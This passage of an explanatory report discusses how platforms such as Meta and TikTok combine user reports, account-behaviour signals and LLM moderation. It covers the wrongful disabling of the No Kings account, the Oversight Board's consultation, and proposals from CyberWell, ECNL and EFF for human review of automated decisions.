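None of these figures covers obfuscated text separately. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains that the common format divides the data by type of content, country and month. The format does not separate out text whose spelling the writer altered, so TikTok could miss most obfuscated insults and still report the same accuracy.

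### User reports and account behaviour

User reports can prompt review of posts that the first layer has published. In the million-post example, the 950,000 published posts include 850 violations, 400 of them obfuscated. If users reported 10% of those violations and 0.1% of the permitted posts, the platform would receive about 1,034 reports, including 85 about violations, 40 of them obfuscated. Reviewing all the reports would take less than nine hours, compared with 83 hours for a random sample that contains four obfuscated violations.

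User reports are less effective against coded language in groups that agree with the message, because the people who understand it have no reason to report it. A group can also mass-report a permitted post to get it removed, so the number of reports alone is weak evidence that a post breaks the rules.

The platform must also judge the report correctly. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, reviewed about 1,400 decisions to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them (Euronews, 2026). People chose which decisions to dispute, so the centre would probably find a lower error rate across all reported posts.

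Account behaviour can reveal a problem even when the text looks harmless, and changing the spelling of a message wouldn't hide that behaviour. In an example from Meta, somebody logged into an account from a new location, then changed the password and edited the profile. A reviewer might see nothing wrong with any one of these actions, but Meta's system recognised the combination as a takeover.

Unusual behaviour can also be innocent. A popular political account can produce the same sort of spike in activity just before a protest as an automated one. In October 2026, Meta's automated systems disabled the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, on the weekend of its planned nationwide protests. The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reports that Meta apologised and blamed systems that act against accounts with very high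 frequencies of posts, shares or comments. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesman attributing the error mainly to a spike in the account's "reading" behaviour.

### How much should people still decide?

The Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's moderation decisions, thinks the No Kings account should have been in cross-check, a programme that gives selected accounts extra review. That would probably have prevented the mistake. But extra protection for prominent accounts is a drawback when those accounts break the rules. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, complains that platforms already enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings.

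CyberWell made this argument in a submission to the Oversight Board's consultation on LLM moderation, which opened on 1 October 2026. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers, how platforms should route posts and escalate them to people, and how outsiders could test and audit the systems. The Board has had confidential early access to Meta's new system and will use what it learned in a forthcoming report with guidance for the whole industry.

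The Board's co-chairs had already given a preliminary view in March, in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of languages with little training data, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They also urged Meta to publish its test results, which would be especially useful if they showed how many obfuscated posts each layer misses.

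CyberWell focuses mainly on abuse that platforms fail to remove. It wants models to interpret coded language, such as a juice-box emoji used to refer to Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews", and to check usernames, comments and audio as well as posts. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a 2025 report that the European civil society organisation ECNL published before the consultation, puts more emphasis on the harm that LLM moderation can do to activists and public debate. The two concerns conflict when a platform sets a threshold, but both are reasons to use more context.

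The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argued in 2020 that platforms should use the automated moderation they adopted during the pandemic only temporarily. Writing for EFF in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) accept that it is permanent and ask under what conditions companies should use it. In the second part of the series, published on 10 July, EFF recommends that automation help human moderators instead of replacing them. Software could flag and prioritise posts, while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. EFF also wants human moderators to decide appeals, companies to audit their systems regularly for bias, and lawmakers to avoid rules that in effect require automated moderation.

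Having a person confirm every automated removal, which goes further than EFF's recommendation, would take TikTok roughly 2,100 people working eight hours every day. That estimate assumes 30 seconds per video and is based on the second quarter of 2026, when TikTok's systems removed about 183 million videos, or 2 million a day. TikTok had 5,807 moderators for the EU alone at the end of 2024, so the number of staff isn't an obvious obstacle.

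Delay is a bigger problem, since a violating video would stay up, or a permitted one would stay hidden, until somebody had watched it. Reviewers would also have to watch the most disturbing material, and York and McSherry think the main benefit of automation is that it spares them from this. Reviewers' checks would prevent many wrongful removals but would miss obfuscated posts that were never flagged. Finding those would require more staff to review user reports and samples of low-scoring posts.
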